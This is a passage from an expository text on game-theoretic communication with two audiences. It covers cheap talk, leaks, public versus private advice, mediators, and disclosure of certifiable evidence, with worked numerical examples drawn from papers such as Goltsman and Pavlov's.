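| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2/3 | −2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Above 2/3 (nobody believes him) | −2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

R learns nothing if the sender's conversation with Q is either completely private or public, but she gains if Q sometimes leaks it. She does best when Q leaks as often as possible without making the sender dishonest. If Q leaks more often than that, the sender stops being honest, and Q is worse off too.

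Leaks can also make a private conversation credible. If nothing leaked, the managers would lie to the analyst in a bad year, since v₁ is −10. But they gain 20 in such a year if the union's negotiator learns the truth, so the analyst can believe a "private" briefing if the chance that it will reach the negotiator is at least one half. Who hears first can also matter. Under one-sided discipline, with v = (25, 25) and w = (−15, −15), the sender would be honest with Q however likely a leak was. If he spoke to R first, he would be honest only if the chance of Q finding out were at least 3/5.

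### When only bad news travels

A receiver who hears nothing keeps her prior belief only if good and bad news are equally likely to leak. Suppose that s₁ is the bad state, and that Q passes on a report of s₁ with probability q but never passes on a report of s₂. If the sender is honest, then R's probability of s₁ after hearing nothing falls from π to

π(1 − q)/(1 − πq).

In the subversion game with equally likely states, if Q leaks only bad news, and does so with probability 1/2, hearing nothing lowers R's probability of the bad state from 1/2 to 1/3. R then acts as if the state were good unless she hears that it is bad. Her average payoff and the sender's condition for honesty are the same as when Q passed on everything at that rate, because R now responds to silence as she would to good news.

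The results change if R is cautious to begin with. Suppose a firm tells its bank how the year is going, and the bank may warn a supplier who is deciding whether to sell to the firm on credit. A bad year has a probability of 10%. Refusing credit is worth 300 to the supplier in a bad year, and granting it is worth 15 in a good one, so without information she refuses. She will grant credit when the bank is silent only if its silence lowers the probability of a bad year below 1/21, which requires the bank to pass on more than 55% of bad news.

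Below a leak rate of 55%, leaks make no difference. The supplier refuses credit whether or not she gets a warning, so the firm is honest with its bank whenever it would be honest if nothing could leak. Above 55%, she grants credit if she hears nothing, so the firm can gain by hiding a bad year. If informing the bank correctly is worth 10 to the firm and credit is worth 15, the firm stays fully honest only up to a leak rate of 2/3.

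Between those limits, the warnings help the supplier only slightly. At a leak rate of 60%, her expected payoff is 31.5, compared with 30 if she always refuses credit. If the bank passed on good news at the same rate, her payoff would be 38.1, because she could refuse credit by default and grant it only after hearing that the year was good.

Silence or a negative message to one person can also make a plan to tell different people different things fail. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what he will say, so this is not cheap talk. In the paper's example, a seller privately advises three buyers whether to buy a product. The first buyer follows a recommendation even if the seller recommends every bad product. The second follows it only if the seller recommends bad products at most half as often as good ones,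 and the third only if he recommends them at most a thousandth as often.

The seller's best private plan is to recommend a good product to everyone and a bad one to each buyer as often as he can while she still follows his recommendations. The third buyer therefore hears "don't buy" only when the product is bad. If she repeats it to the other two, they learn that the product is bad, and the seller's average payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002. He can protect himself by sometimes advising against good products too, so that a leaked "don't buy" no longer proves the product is bad. He then gets about 0.22, whichever single message leaks.

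This seller cannot break his rule, so leaks harm him only through what the buyers infer. A cheap-talk sender can also respond to the risk of a leak by lying to the person he is talking to.

### Conversations that survive exposure

Two people who each hold part of the information have another way to deal with exposure. Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025), in *Subversive Conversations*, consider two players who want the same thing and must combine what they know to accept or reject a proposal. An observer with partly different interests sees and understands every message, and can object to the decision. The players subvert him if they always make the decision they would have made in secret and he never has grounds to object. (This is a different use of the word from Farrell and Gibbons's.)

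In the simplest example, two managers are considering a new mine. X knows its economic benefit and Y knows its environmental cost. The benefit and the cost can each be 0, 1/2 or 1, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The mine is good if the benefit exceeds the cost, mediocre if they are equal and bad if the cost is higher. The managers want to go ahead unless the mine is bad. The public dislikes mediocre mines as much as bad ones, and will object unless there is at least an even chance that the mine is good.

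The managers can't exchange figures, because if X opened by saying that the benefit was 0, Y would accept only if the cost was also 0, and the public would know that the mine was mediocre. Instead, X begins by saying only whether the benefit is medium. If it is, Y rejects the mine when the cost is high and accepts it otherwise. If it isn't, Y accepts when the cost is low and otherwise says only that the cost is not low. X then rejects the mine if the benefit is 0 and accepts it if the benefit is 1.

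| What the public hears before acceptance | Good possibility | Mediocre possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is medium | Benefit 1/2, cost 0 | Benefit 1/2, cost 1/2 |
| The benefit is not medium; the cost is low | Benefit 1, cost 0 | Benefit 0, cost 0 |
| The benefit is not medium; the cost is not low | Benefit 1, cost 1/2 | Benefit 1, cost 1 |

The managers reject all three bad mines and accept the other six. After each acceptance, the public thinks the mine is equally likely to be good or mediocre, so it doesn't object. Neither manager has a reason to deviate, because both already get what they want. If a good mine is worth 1 to the public and any other is worth −1, the public gains nothing on average from the managers' decisions. It would gain an average of 1/3 if only good mines went ahead.

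The example depends on the public's standard of proof. Every acceptance leaves exactly even odds, so a public that required better odds would object each time. In general, Antic and colleagues require the states in which everyone favours acceptance to be at least as likely in total as those in which only the players do. This condition would be enough for a single manager who knew both figures, because she could announce her decision without explanation. Two managers have to meet it after every message, which may be impossible.

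Suppose each manager has either good or bad news. The managers want to accept if at least one of them has good news, but the public wants them to accept only if both do. If Y accepts whenever her news is good, the only other case in which the managers want to accept is when X alone has good news. The public would then know that Y's news was bad, and it would object. The same problem arises if X decides first, and holding back some of the good news for a later round only postpones the problem. Antic and colleagues show that no conversation avoids it, however likely it is that both managers have good news.

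Subversion is possible in a wide range of other cases. Suppose a hiring committee favours the first of two candidates, whose abilities come from the same distribution. Member X knows the first candidate's ability and member Y knows the second's. Each says whether her candidate is in the middle half of the distribution. If only one is, the member who knows that candidate reveals the exact ability and the other member decides. If the first candidate is the one in the middle half, the second is equally likely to be in the bottom quarter or the top quarter, so an observer who sees the committee choose the first candidate should think it at least 50% likely that this was the better one. If both or neither are in the middle half, the members start again within the range that remains. Each exchange has a 50% chance of leading to a decision, and the members can use the same script however strong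 their bias.

Each player's messages can change only the observer's beliefs about what that player knows. The paper shows that, for any finite set of possible signals, subversion is possible exactly when a sequence of such changes can lead from the prior to beliefs under which the observer accepts every decision the players want. The argument assumes that the two signals are independent. If they are correlated, the players may be able to refer to each other's information in ways that the observer can't decode.

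The observer must also be unable to control the procedure. In the mining example, he could prevent subversion by letting X make one statement and then requiring Y to decide. To make the right choice for every possible cost, Y would have to know whether the benefit was 0, and accepting a mine with no benefit would then reveal that it was mediocre.

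## Telling each audience a different amount

A sender with two receivers can be exact with one and vague with the other. Goltsman and Pavlov work out how much each receiver can learn when the state varies continuously.

Suppose the adviser, who knows how serious a threat is, now advises two ministers with separate budgets. As before, the threat θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and he wants each minister to spend exactly θ. The interior minister wants to spend θ + b₁ and the defence minister wants to spend θ + b₂. The adviser's total loss is the sum of the squared differences between each budget and θ. Neither minister cares what the other spends.

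### One conversation or two

When the adviser speaks to the ministers privately, each minister therefore learns what she would learn if the other did not exist. He can inform her only if her bias is smaller than 1/4 in either direction.

A public statement gives both ministers the same estimate of the threat, m. The interior minister then spends m + b₁ and the defence minister spends m + b₂, so the adviser's loss is

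(m + b₁ − θ)² + (m + b₂ − θ)² = 2(m + b − θ)² + ½(b₁ − b₂)²,

where b is the average of b₁ and b₂. Nothing he says can change the last term. The rest is twice the loss he would have with a single minister whose bias was b, so in public he speaks as he would speak to her. A public statement can inform anyone only if the average bias is smaller than 1/4. Goltsman and Pavlov prove the same rule for other losses that rise at an increasing rate with distance, provided that the adviser's loss function is the same for both ministers. It also describes an adviser who faces one minister and thinks she is equally likely to have either bias.

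If the interior minister agrees with the adviser (b₁ = 0) and the defence minister wants to spend 1/2 more than the adviser does, the interior minister can learn the exact threat in private. The defence minister learns nothing in private because her bias is too large. Neither learns anything in public, because the average bias is 1/4. This case is called subversion, and the adviser prefers to talk privately.

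If the biases are −1/2 and 1/2, neither minister can believe anything in private, but the average bias is zero and both can learn the exact threat in public. When the adviser tells the truth, each budget is 1/2 away from what he wants, and his total loss is 1/2. If he overstates the threat by an amount Δ, his loss becomes

(Δ − 1/2)² + (Δ + 1/2)² = 1/2 + 2Δ².

Any lie therefore makes him worse off, however large the two biases are, as long as they cancel.

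Opposed temptations are enough by themselves here, unlike in the two-state model, because the adviser's loss grows faster the further a budget is from θ. Overstating the threat moves the interior minister's budget closer to θ and the defence minister's further away, and the adviser always loses more from the second change than he gains from the first. But full honesty requires the biases to cancel exactly. If the defence minister wanted to spend 0.6 more instead of 0.5, the average bias would be 0.05, and the adviser could make only three distinct public statements.

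The choice between private and public advice is harder when each conveys some information. Suppose the interior minister again agrees with the adviser and the defence minister's bias is between 1/4 and 1/2. In private, the interior minister learns everything and the defence minister learns nothing. In public, the average bias is between 1/8 and 1/4, so the adviser can credibly say "low" or "high", and both ministers learn a little. This is one-sided discipline, because the defence minister can believe the adviser only when the interior minister is also listening.

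As with a single minister, the adviser's expected loss is the sum of the ministers' own expected losses and their squared biases. The channel doesn't affect the biases, so before he learns the threat, he prefers whichever channel gives the ministers the smaller total loss. With private talk, that total is 1/12 (about 0.083), all of it the defence minister's. With public talk, it is 1/24 + b₂²/2, divided equally between the two ministers. The adviser therefore prefers public talk if b₂ is below about 0.289 and private talk if it is above. If b₂ = 0.4, for example, he would publicly say "high" only for threats above 0.9. Compared with private talk, the defence minister's loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.061, while the interior minister's would rise from zero to 0.061. The main conflict over the channel is therefore between the ministers, since the defence minister does better with public talk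 and the interior minister does better with private talk.

If b₂ is below 1/4, the defence minister can also learn something in private, and the better channel keeps changing as her bias shrinks. Public talk is better until her bias falls to about 0.204. Private talk is then at least as good until her bias reaches about 0.044, where public talk becomes better again over a small range.

More generally, if the ministers' average bias is large, private talk is at least as good for the adviser as public talk. If the average is small and their biases are far apart, public talk is better. If the average is small and their biases are close together, either channel may be better, and if their biases are identical the channel makes no difference. These comparisons assume that the parties use the most informative equilibrium each channel allows.

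Goltsman and Pavlov settle part of the ambiguous case by showing that public talk is better if the ministers' biases differ but would allow the same number of distinct statements in private. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser can make two statements to each minister, in private or in public. The ministers' total loss is about 0.092 in private and 0.087 in public. For a given number of statements, each minister's loss rises with the square of the bias the adviser responds to. In public he responds to the average bias, 0.15, and two losses at 0.15 add up to less than one at 0.1 and one at 0.2.

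The simple average applies when the adviser cares equally about both budgets. With squared losses and unequal weights, he behaves as if his bias were the weighted average of the two biases. When the biases are 0 and 1/2, putting 80% of the weight on the interior minister's budget lowers the effective bias from 1/4 to 1/10, so the adviser can speak informatively in public. As in the two-state model, caring more about the receiver he agrees with turns subversion into one-sided discipline. An earlier version of Goltsman and Pavlov's paper extends the weighted-average rule to more than two receivers.

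With more listeners, a sender can also choose which of them hear a statement together. In *Essays on Strategic Communication*, Habu (2023) studies a politician who wants as many votes as possible and can speak publicly within each group of voters while keeping the groups separate. Suppose the politician cares about one of three issues, A, B or C, each equally likely. Of four swing voters, one cares about A, one about B and two about C. Each will vote for him if she is at least 60% sure that he shares her concern.

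If the politician speaks to all four voters together, the C voters can't believe him when he claims to care about C, because every politician would say so if it could win both their votes. He can be sure of at most one vote. But he can instead hold two meetings, one with the A voter and a C voter, and the other with the B voter and the other C voter. At each meeting he names his true issue if someone there shares it, and otherwise names one of those two voters' issues at random. Whichever issue he names, the probability that he means it is two thirds, so he wins one vote at each meeting.

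These meetings would fail if the voters needed to be more than two thirds sure. Habu finds that speaking to everyone together is best when voters are sceptical enough. The politician should put voters who already support him in a separate group, because he doesn't need to persuade them.

### A public statement and a private detail

An adviser can also make a public statement and then add something in private. Goltsman and Pavlov's first example has biases of 0 and 1/4. If the adviser speaks only in private, the interior minister learns everything and the defence minister learns nothing. If the adviser speaks only in public, the average bias of 1/8 applies, and the adviser can tell both ministers whether the threat is below or above 3/4.

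In the combined arrangement, he first announces "Low" if the threat is below a cutoff x and "High" otherwise. After "High", he privately tells only the interior minister the exact threat. After "Low", he tells neither minister anything more. If they believe him, they spend the following amounts.

| Public statement | Interior minister | Defence minister |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | x/2 | x/2 + 1/4 |
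| "High" | θ | (1 + x)/2 + 1/4 |

An adviser who sees a threat of exactly x must be indifferent between the two announcements. After "High" the interior minister spends what he wants, so his only loss comes from the defence budget. The condition is

(x/2)² + (x/2 − 1/4)² = (3/4 − x/2)²,

which simplifies to x² + 2x − 2 = 0 and gives x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The ministers therefore spend 0.366 and 0.616 after "Low", and θ and 1.116 after "High".

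The expected payoffs below are expected losses with a minus sign.

| Arrangement | Adviser | Interior minister | Defence minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | −0.146 | 0 | −0.083 |
| Public messages only | −0.135 | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| Public statement, then private detail | −0.129 | −0.033 | −0.034 |

Both ministers do better with the combined arrangement than with public messages alone, although the interior minister would still prefer a purely private conversation.

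The public statement works because it stops the adviser from telling a lie that would benefit him. Suppose the threat is 0.8. If he honestly announces "High", the interior minister spends the right amount and the defence minister spends 0.316 too much, so the adviser's loss is about 0.10. If the ministers could not compare what they heard, he would tell the interior minister the truth and tell the defence minister that the threat was low. She would then spend 0.616, and his loss would be only about 0.03. In public, both ministers would hear "Low". The interior minister would then spend 0.366, far too little, and the adviser's total loss would be about 0.22.

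This also explains why the adviser has to keep details from the interior minister, who agrees with him completely. If he told her the exact threat after "Low" as well, he could respond to a threat just above the cutoff by announcing "Low" and privately telling her that it was just below, which would barely distort her budget. The public statement would then in effect matter only to the defence minister, whose bias is too large for her to believe it. Keeping the interior minister uninformed after "Low" deters the adviser from announcing it falsely, because a false "Low" would lead her to set the wrong budget. Withholding the details after "High" instead would not work, because the adviser is tempted to understate the threat.

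Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge a weakness in this arrangement. Once the adviser has announced "Low", he and the interior minister would both gain if he told her the rest. It is an equilibrium for her to ignore him, since babbling always is, but they would find it hard to keep this up if they were free to talk. If both ministers expected the adviser to tell her the rest, the defence minister could no longer believe "Low". The example is therefore most convincing when something prevents a second conversation.

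Goltsman and Pavlov prove that combined talk does better than public talk for any nonzero b₂ between −1/2 and 1/2, provided b₁ is close enough to zero. Combined talk does not always beat private talk. With biases of 0 and 1/8, for instance, the best private equilibrium gives the adviser as much as he could get from any form of communication.

In their second example, both receivers have a bias of 1/4, and neither can learn anything from private or public messages. The receivers might be a firm's lender and its shareholders, with the firm tempted to understate business conditions to both. The firm can meet the lender privately, and the shareholders can see whether they meet but can't hear what the firm says. The firm holds a meeting only if conditions are in roughly the bottom 2% or the top 7% of the range, and then tells the lender which.

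| Conditions | Lender's action | Shareholders' action |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad (meeting) | 0.261 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary (no meeting) | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Very good (meeting) | 1.216 | 0.991 |

Suppose conditions are at 0.4, so the firm wants both actions to be 0.4. It would like the lender to think that conditions were very bad, because the lender would then choose 0.261, which is much closer to 0.4 than 0.727 is. But the firm can say so only at a meeting. The shareholders would see that a meeting was held but not what was said, and since about three meetings in four follow very good news, they would raise their action to 0.991. The firm would lose more from this than it gained from the lender.

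The firm's payoff rises modestly, from −0.292 without communication to −0.266, but only if the firm never tells the shareholders which kind of meeting took place. The same arrangement can inform receivers whom ordinary public talk cannot. Goltsman and Pavlov show that if one receiver's bias is close to zero but not exactly zero, an equilibrium of this kind gives the other receiver some information, however biased she is. They do not claim that this kind of equilibrium is generally the best for the sender.

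### What a mediator adds

A neutral mediator can sometimes improve the outcome further. The adviser secretly reports the threat to the mediator, who then privately recommends an amount to each minister. The mediator can't check the report, and the ministers are free to ignore the recommendations. By the revelation principle, a suitably designed mediator can reproduce the outcome of any conversation, so the best mediated outcome is also the best that any form of talk can achieve.

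The mediator's advantage is the ability to add noise. In the example with biases of 0 and 1/4, the best mediator passes the exact threat on to the interior minister. Under Goltsman and Pavlov's formula, the mediator recommends that the defence minister spend 1 if the adviser reports a threat of at least 5/6. If the adviser reports a lower threat, the mediator recommends 2/3 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise.

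Without the noise, the defence minister would spend 7/6 if she learned that the threat was at least 5/6. An adviser who saw a threat of 0.85 would then report a lower one, because she would respond by spending 2/3, which is closer to 0.85 than 7/6 is. With the noise, a recommendation to spend 1 no longer proves that the threat is severe. The average threat given that recommendation is only 3/4, so after adding her bias of 1/4 the minister is willing to spend exactly 1. That is close enough to 0.85 for the adviser to report honestly. His expected payoff rises to −0.125, the interior minister loses nothing, and the defence minister's payoff is −0.0625.

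Goltsman and Pavlov prove that the sender does best with a separate noisy channel to each receiver, and no link between the two messages, if both receivers are biased in the same direction by less than 1/2 or if one of them has no bias. The public statement in their first example helps only because the sender has no mediator to add noise. With two biases of 1/4, separate mediators raise his payoff from −0.266 with the observed meetings to −0.25.

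The ministers may not need a mediator, since each can supply the noise for the other. In the first example, the interior minister could give the adviser a password. Nine times in ten she gives the defence minister the same password, and otherwise a different one, without telling the adviser which. To report a threat below 5/6, the adviser repeats his password to the defence minister, and to report a higher one he says something else. The defence minister spends 2/3 if the passwords match and 1 if they do not. The interior minister learns nothing about the threat by helping, and she has no reason to cheat because she doesn't care about the other budget. Conversations like this can reproduce the best mediator's results whenever both biases are between 0 and 1/2 or both are between −1/2 and 0. With a single receiver, that is possible only up to a bias of 1/8.

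When the biases point in opposite directions, linking the two conversations can be valuable. If they cancel exactly, no arrangement is better than a truthful public statement, even with a mediator. For other opposed biases, the best arrangement is unknown. In Goltsman and Pavlov's third example, the biases are 1/40 and −11/40. The sender's payoff is −0.151 with the best private mediator and −0.149 with the best public one, but −0.146 with a public statement followed by a private detail and no mediator.

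*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) finds another difference between public and private mediation when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. A mediator who speaks privately to two receivers can sometimes give the sender more than cheap talk would and as much as he could get by committing in advance to a disclosure rule, but a mediator who speaks publicly can't do both.

### When each receiver can believe something different

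In Goltsman and Pavlov's model, a sender who can inform each receiver in private can always inform both in public. With three separate states, however, he can be partly honest by revealing one state and pooling the other two. If he privately reveals a different state to each receiver in this way, a public version may be impossible. McLean calls this case mutual subversion.

In McLean's example, an organiser seeks two sponsors for a project, which may be One, Two or Three. Sponsor Q likes One best, accepts Two and would obstruct Three. Sponsor R likes Three best, accepts Two and would obstruct One. McLean specifies only the signs of the organiser's payoffs, and the numbers below are one set that fits. Each sponsor has one correct response to each project, and any other response is worth nothing to her or to the organiser.

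| | One (20% likely) | Two (60% likely) | Three (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser's gain if Q responds correctly | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Organiser's gain if R responds correctly | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Organiser's gain if both do | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Q's own gain from responding correctly | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| R's own gain from responding correctly | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In private, the organiser can't be fully honest with Q, because he would never admit to Three. But he can tell her truthfully whether the project is One. If he says it isn't, Q thinks there is a three-in-four chance that it is Two. Responding to Two is then worth 1.5 to her on average, compared with 1 for responding to Three, so she responds to Two.

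The organiser has no reason to lie to Q. If the project is One, he gets 2 for saying so and nothing for denying it. If it is Two, he gets 1 for denying that it is One and nothing for claiming that it is. If it is Three, Q responds incorrectly whatever he says, so he may as well tell the truth. In the same way, he can tell R whether the project is Three.

In public, he would not reveal that the project was One, because R's obstruction would hurt him more than Q's enthusiasm would help. He would get −1 if he revealed it, but 0 if he left both sponsors to assume that the project was Two. The same is true of Three. He also could not credibly reveal only whether the project was Two. If he said that it wasn't, the sponsors would think One and Three equally likely, and each would prepare to obstruct the project she opposed. An organiser with project One would then lose 3 because of R, so he would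 claim that it was Two. An organiser with project Three would make the same claim, so the sponsors could not believe it.

Randomising does not help, because any public message that persuaded Q to respond to One would make R do the same, and the organiser could avoid that by saying something else. So public talk never changes what either sponsor does.

| Average payoff | Organiser | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
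| Private talk | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Public talk | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

This cannot happen in the two-state model, because a sender who informs both receivers in private without randomising must tell each of them the whole truth, and full honesty always carries over to public talk. McLean shows that partial honesty also carries over if the organiser reveals the same state to both receivers in private. Here it does not, because Q learns whether the project is One and R learns whether it is Three, and no single public statement can give each receiver exactly what they learn in private.

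In Goltsman and Pavlov's model the sender can also be partly honest, and he often tells the receivers different amounts. But each receiver's bias is the same in every state, and the average of two biases can't exceed the larger one in size. If both are below 1/4 in size, so is the average, and some public talk must be possible. With states equally likely and squared losses, the more biased receiver also never does worse in public than in private. Moving to public talk therefore can't harm both receivers, though one may lose a great deal of information. The organiser has no constant bias, since he wants Q to recognise One and not to recognise Three.

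Mutual subversion also depends on the sponsors' stakes. If Q gained 4 from recognising One and only 1 from recognising Three, and R the reverse, then "not Two" would lead each sponsor to back her favourite project instead of preparing to obstruct the other. The organiser would get 2 from telling the truth, whichever project he had, and nothing from lying. He could then credibly say in public whether the project was Two, even though his own payoffs were unchanged. The receivers' stakes can determine whether a sender can be partly honest when there are three states, but they don't affect whether he can be fully honest.

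## When the sender holds evidence

So far the firm's managers could only talk. Suppose instead that they have audited accounts, which they can publish or withhold but cannot forge. Mathis calls information certifiable when the messages available to a sender vary with what he knows. Audited accounts qualify because a firm that had a bad year has none showing a good one. Listeners can then draw conclusions from what the managers fail to show.

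### Why silence gives the sender away

*The Influence of Proprietary Disclosure Costs on the Decision to Go Public* (Marra, 2001) traces the main argument to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They showed that a seller who can prove the quality of his goods at no cost will end up revealing it, even if it is poor.

Suppose an owner wants to sell a firm that is equally likely to be worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. Investors know that he has accounts proving its value, and they pay what they expect the firm to be worth. If they expected no owner to publish the accounts, they would pay 30 for any firm, so owners of firms worth 40 or 50 would gain by publishing them. Once those owners publish, the remaining firms are worth 20 on average, so the owner of a firm worth 30 publishes too.

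| Firms whose owners publish | Possible values of a silent firm | Price of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| 40, 50 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10 | 10 |

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops only when investors assume that a silent owner has the worst possible firm, and by then they know what every firm is worth. Marra compares it with George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which sellers can't prove how good their cars are. Sellers of above-average cars also refuse an average price, but they can only leave the market, and they keep leaving until only the worst cars are for sale.

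The argument needs several conditions:

- The receivers know that the sender has the evidence.
- Showing it costs him nothing.
- He cannot forge it.
- The receivers know which way he wants to push their beliefs, and it is the same way in every state.
- They draw the right conclusion from silence.

Robert Verrecchia relaxed the second condition in 1983. Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and publishing the accounts lowers it by 10. Owners of firms worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors pay 10 for a silent firm. An owner whose firm is worth exactly 20 is indifferent, because he gets 10 either way. Investors can no longer assume the worst about a silent firm, since its owner may only have news that is not good enough to justify the cost of publishing.

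### Listeners who fear opposite things

Investors worry that a silent firm is doing badly, but a potential competitor may suspect that it is doing well. If the competitor is the only listener, unravelling runs in the other direction. *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun, 2011) models an established firm that knows both market demand and its own costs. Every type of firm discloses except the one with high demand and high costs, the type most attractive to an entrant, so silence reveals that type too.

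Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Marra describes in detail, includes both audiences. A listed firm wants the highest share price and can publish its value or stay silent. A rival enters the market if it expects the value to be above a threshold, and its entry costs the firm a fixed amount. Suppose the value is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70 and entry costs the firm 50. The following is an equilibrium.

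| Firm's value | What the firm does | Does the rival enter? | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Stays silent | No | 40 |
| 40 to 70 | Publishes | No | The firm's value |
| 70 to 90 | Stays silent | No | 40 |
| 90 to 100 | Publishes | Yes | The firm's value minus 50 |

Silent firms are worth 40 on average, which is too little to attract the rival. A firm worth 80 would get a price of only 30 if it published, because the rival would enter. It therefore stays silent, as the weak firms do, and accepts 40. As a result, neither investors nor the rival can tell from a firm's silence whether its news is good or bad.

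The second audience makes this silence possible, but full disclosure remains an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model. If investors and the rival both assume that a silent firm has the news that would be worst for it to reveal, which in this example is a value of zero, every firm does at least as well by publishing. Wagenhofer nevertheless expects partial disclosure where both equilibria exist, because firms prefer it. In the example, it raises the average share price from 35 to 45 because the rival enters 10% of the time instead of 30%. Marra cites a 1995 study by Ronald King and David Wallin that supports this expectation.

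Partial disclosure also requires the firm's concerns about the two audiences to be roughly balanced. If entry is both very likely and very costly to the firm, everyone knows that the firm mainly fears the rival, and silence looks like an attempt to hide good news. If entry is neither very likely nor very costly, the firm mainly cares about investors, and silence looks like an attempt to hide bad news. In both cases the firm discloses everything.

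Full disclosure also stops being an equilibrium when Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, adds a fixed cost of publishing to Wagenhofer's model. In the example, a firm worth zero could then save the cost by saying nothing, and its listeners would think no worse of it.

### Public and private proof

Wagenhofer's firm has to speak in public, but Koessler compares public with private certification in a simple class of games with one sender and two receivers. Certifiable statements rule out mutual discipline but allow mutual subversion, so the sender may reveal everything in private but not in public. When this happens, the sender is always better off with public communication. In other cases he may prefer either channel.

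Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model gives a simple version of these results if the sender can either prove the true state or say nothing. (This derivation is not Koessler's.) With evidence, the sender needs to gain from being believed in only one state, rather than in both as with talk alone. If v₂ is not negative, Q can treat silence as a sign of s₁. A sender in s₂ then has no reason to withhold his proof, and a sender in s₁ gets the same result whether he shows his or not.

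Mutual discipline therefore disappears. If the sender can't inform either receiver in private, all four of his gains must be negative, so he wants both receivers to be wrong in both states. Addressing them together doesn't change that. The managers who needed a public announcement to be believed about their profits can now inform each listener separately, because the analyst takes silence to mean a bad year and the negotiator takes it to mean a good one.

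Now suppose a high rating is worth 20 to the managers in a bad year, when they urgently need to borrow, and 10 in a good one. Modest wage demands are worth 10 in a bad year and 20 in a good one, when the union could otherwise demand a lot. So v = (−20, 10) and w = (10, −20). In private, the managers can prove a good year to the analyst and a bad year to the negotiator. If they see no proof, the analyst can assume the year was bad and the negotiator can assume it was good.

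In public, both listeners observe the same silence. If they take it to mean a bad year, managers who had a good year face modest wage demands, worth 20 to them, whereas proving the good year would get them a high rating, worth 10. If both take it to mean a good year, managers who had a bad year get a high rating, worth 20, whereas proving the bad year would get them modest wage demands, worth 10. Whichever belief the listeners settle on, managers in one of the two years prefer it to the truth. This is mutual subversion, and it arises because the worst outcome for each type of manager is to be recognised as that type. In Wagenhofer's model, the worst outcome for every firm is to be thought worthless.

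| Sender's gains (v; w) | With talk alone | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (25, 25); (−15, −15) | One-sided discipline | One-sided discipline |
| (10, 10); (−15, −15) | Subversion | Subversion |
| (10, 10); (15, −15) | Subversion | Can inform both on either channel |
| (−10, 20); (20, −10) | Mutual discipline | Can inform both on either channel |
| (−20, 10); (10, −20) | No communication | Mutual subversion, for some receivers |

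The third row describes the firm that faces investors and a potential rival. If the firm can prove weak demand, the rival can treat silence as a sign of strong demand. Evidence does not help in the second row, because the sender wants R to be wrong in both states. Whichever state she assumed when he was silent, he would prefer to stay silent whenever that assumption was false.

The result in the last row depends on the receivers' stakes, unlike full honesty in cheap talk. Suppose the analyst gives a high rating if the probability of a good year is above one third, and the negotiator makes large demands only if it is above two thirds. At even odds, managers who stay silent get a high rating and modest demands, worth 30 in total, compared with 10 for publishing. If the two thresholds were swapped, even odds would produce a low rating and large demands, and the managers would publish whether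 the year was good or bad.

Full disclosure in public would be easier if the analyst could take silence to mean a bad year while the negotiator took it to mean a good one. Koessler stresses that the strong version of sequential equilibrium rules this out by requiring both to hold the same belief. This requirement seems reasonable for two people who start with the same information and see the same thing, although real listeners may well differ.

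The sender also has a simple reason to prefer public communication. He can always publish his proof, so if he stays silent in public, he must be doing at least as well as he would if both receivers knew the truth. But unravelling in private is not guaranteed when there are only two actions. If an analyst would give a high rating without seeing any accounts, the managers gain nothing by showing good ones and may stay silent in private too.

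### When there may be nothing to show

Receivers often don't know whether the sender has any evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt is enough to stop unravelling if a manager without evidence can't prove that he has none. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager has no evidence or is hiding it.

Suppose that a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that its manager has evidence of the value with probability p. He publishes if the value is above a threshold t. The price of a silent firm is an average over managers who know nothing, whose firms are worth 50 on average, and managers who are hiding values below t. At the threshold itself, the manager must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this price must equal t:

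t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)].

The solution is t = 100r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of 1 − p.

| Probability that the manager has evidence | He hides values below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even when 99% of managers have evidence, those with the worst news can still hide it by passing as managers who have none. Investors therefore undervalue the firms of managers who know nothing. When 75% of managers have evidence, investors value these firms at 33, although they are worth 50 on average.

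Marra uses the model to predict that bad news will tend to come out late, because managers become more likely to have the figures as the end of a reporting period approaches. Marra also predicts that bad news from another source, such as the press, can force a manager to publish mediocre results he would otherwise have hidden, because they now look better than what investors assume. In a 1995 extension by Dye and Sri Sridhar, one firm's disclosure makes investors think its competitors are more likely to have similar information, so those competitors find it harder to claim they have none.

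With two audiences, the same doubt allows a sender to disclose selectively. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and the managers have accounts 40% of the time. They meet the two listeners separately, and show good accounts only to the analyst and bad accounts only to the negotiator. An analyst who sees nothing then puts the probability of a good year at 37.5%, and a negotiator who sees nothing puts it at 62.5%. Each knows that the managers may have shown accounts to the other, but she can't be sure they had any.

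### Forecasts for investors and competitors

Much of what investors want to know is about the future, and a firm can't prove a forecast when it makes one. Two accounting papers model this problem as cheap talk by a listed firm that has to speak in public. They reach opposite conclusions about how a competitor affects the firm's credibility.

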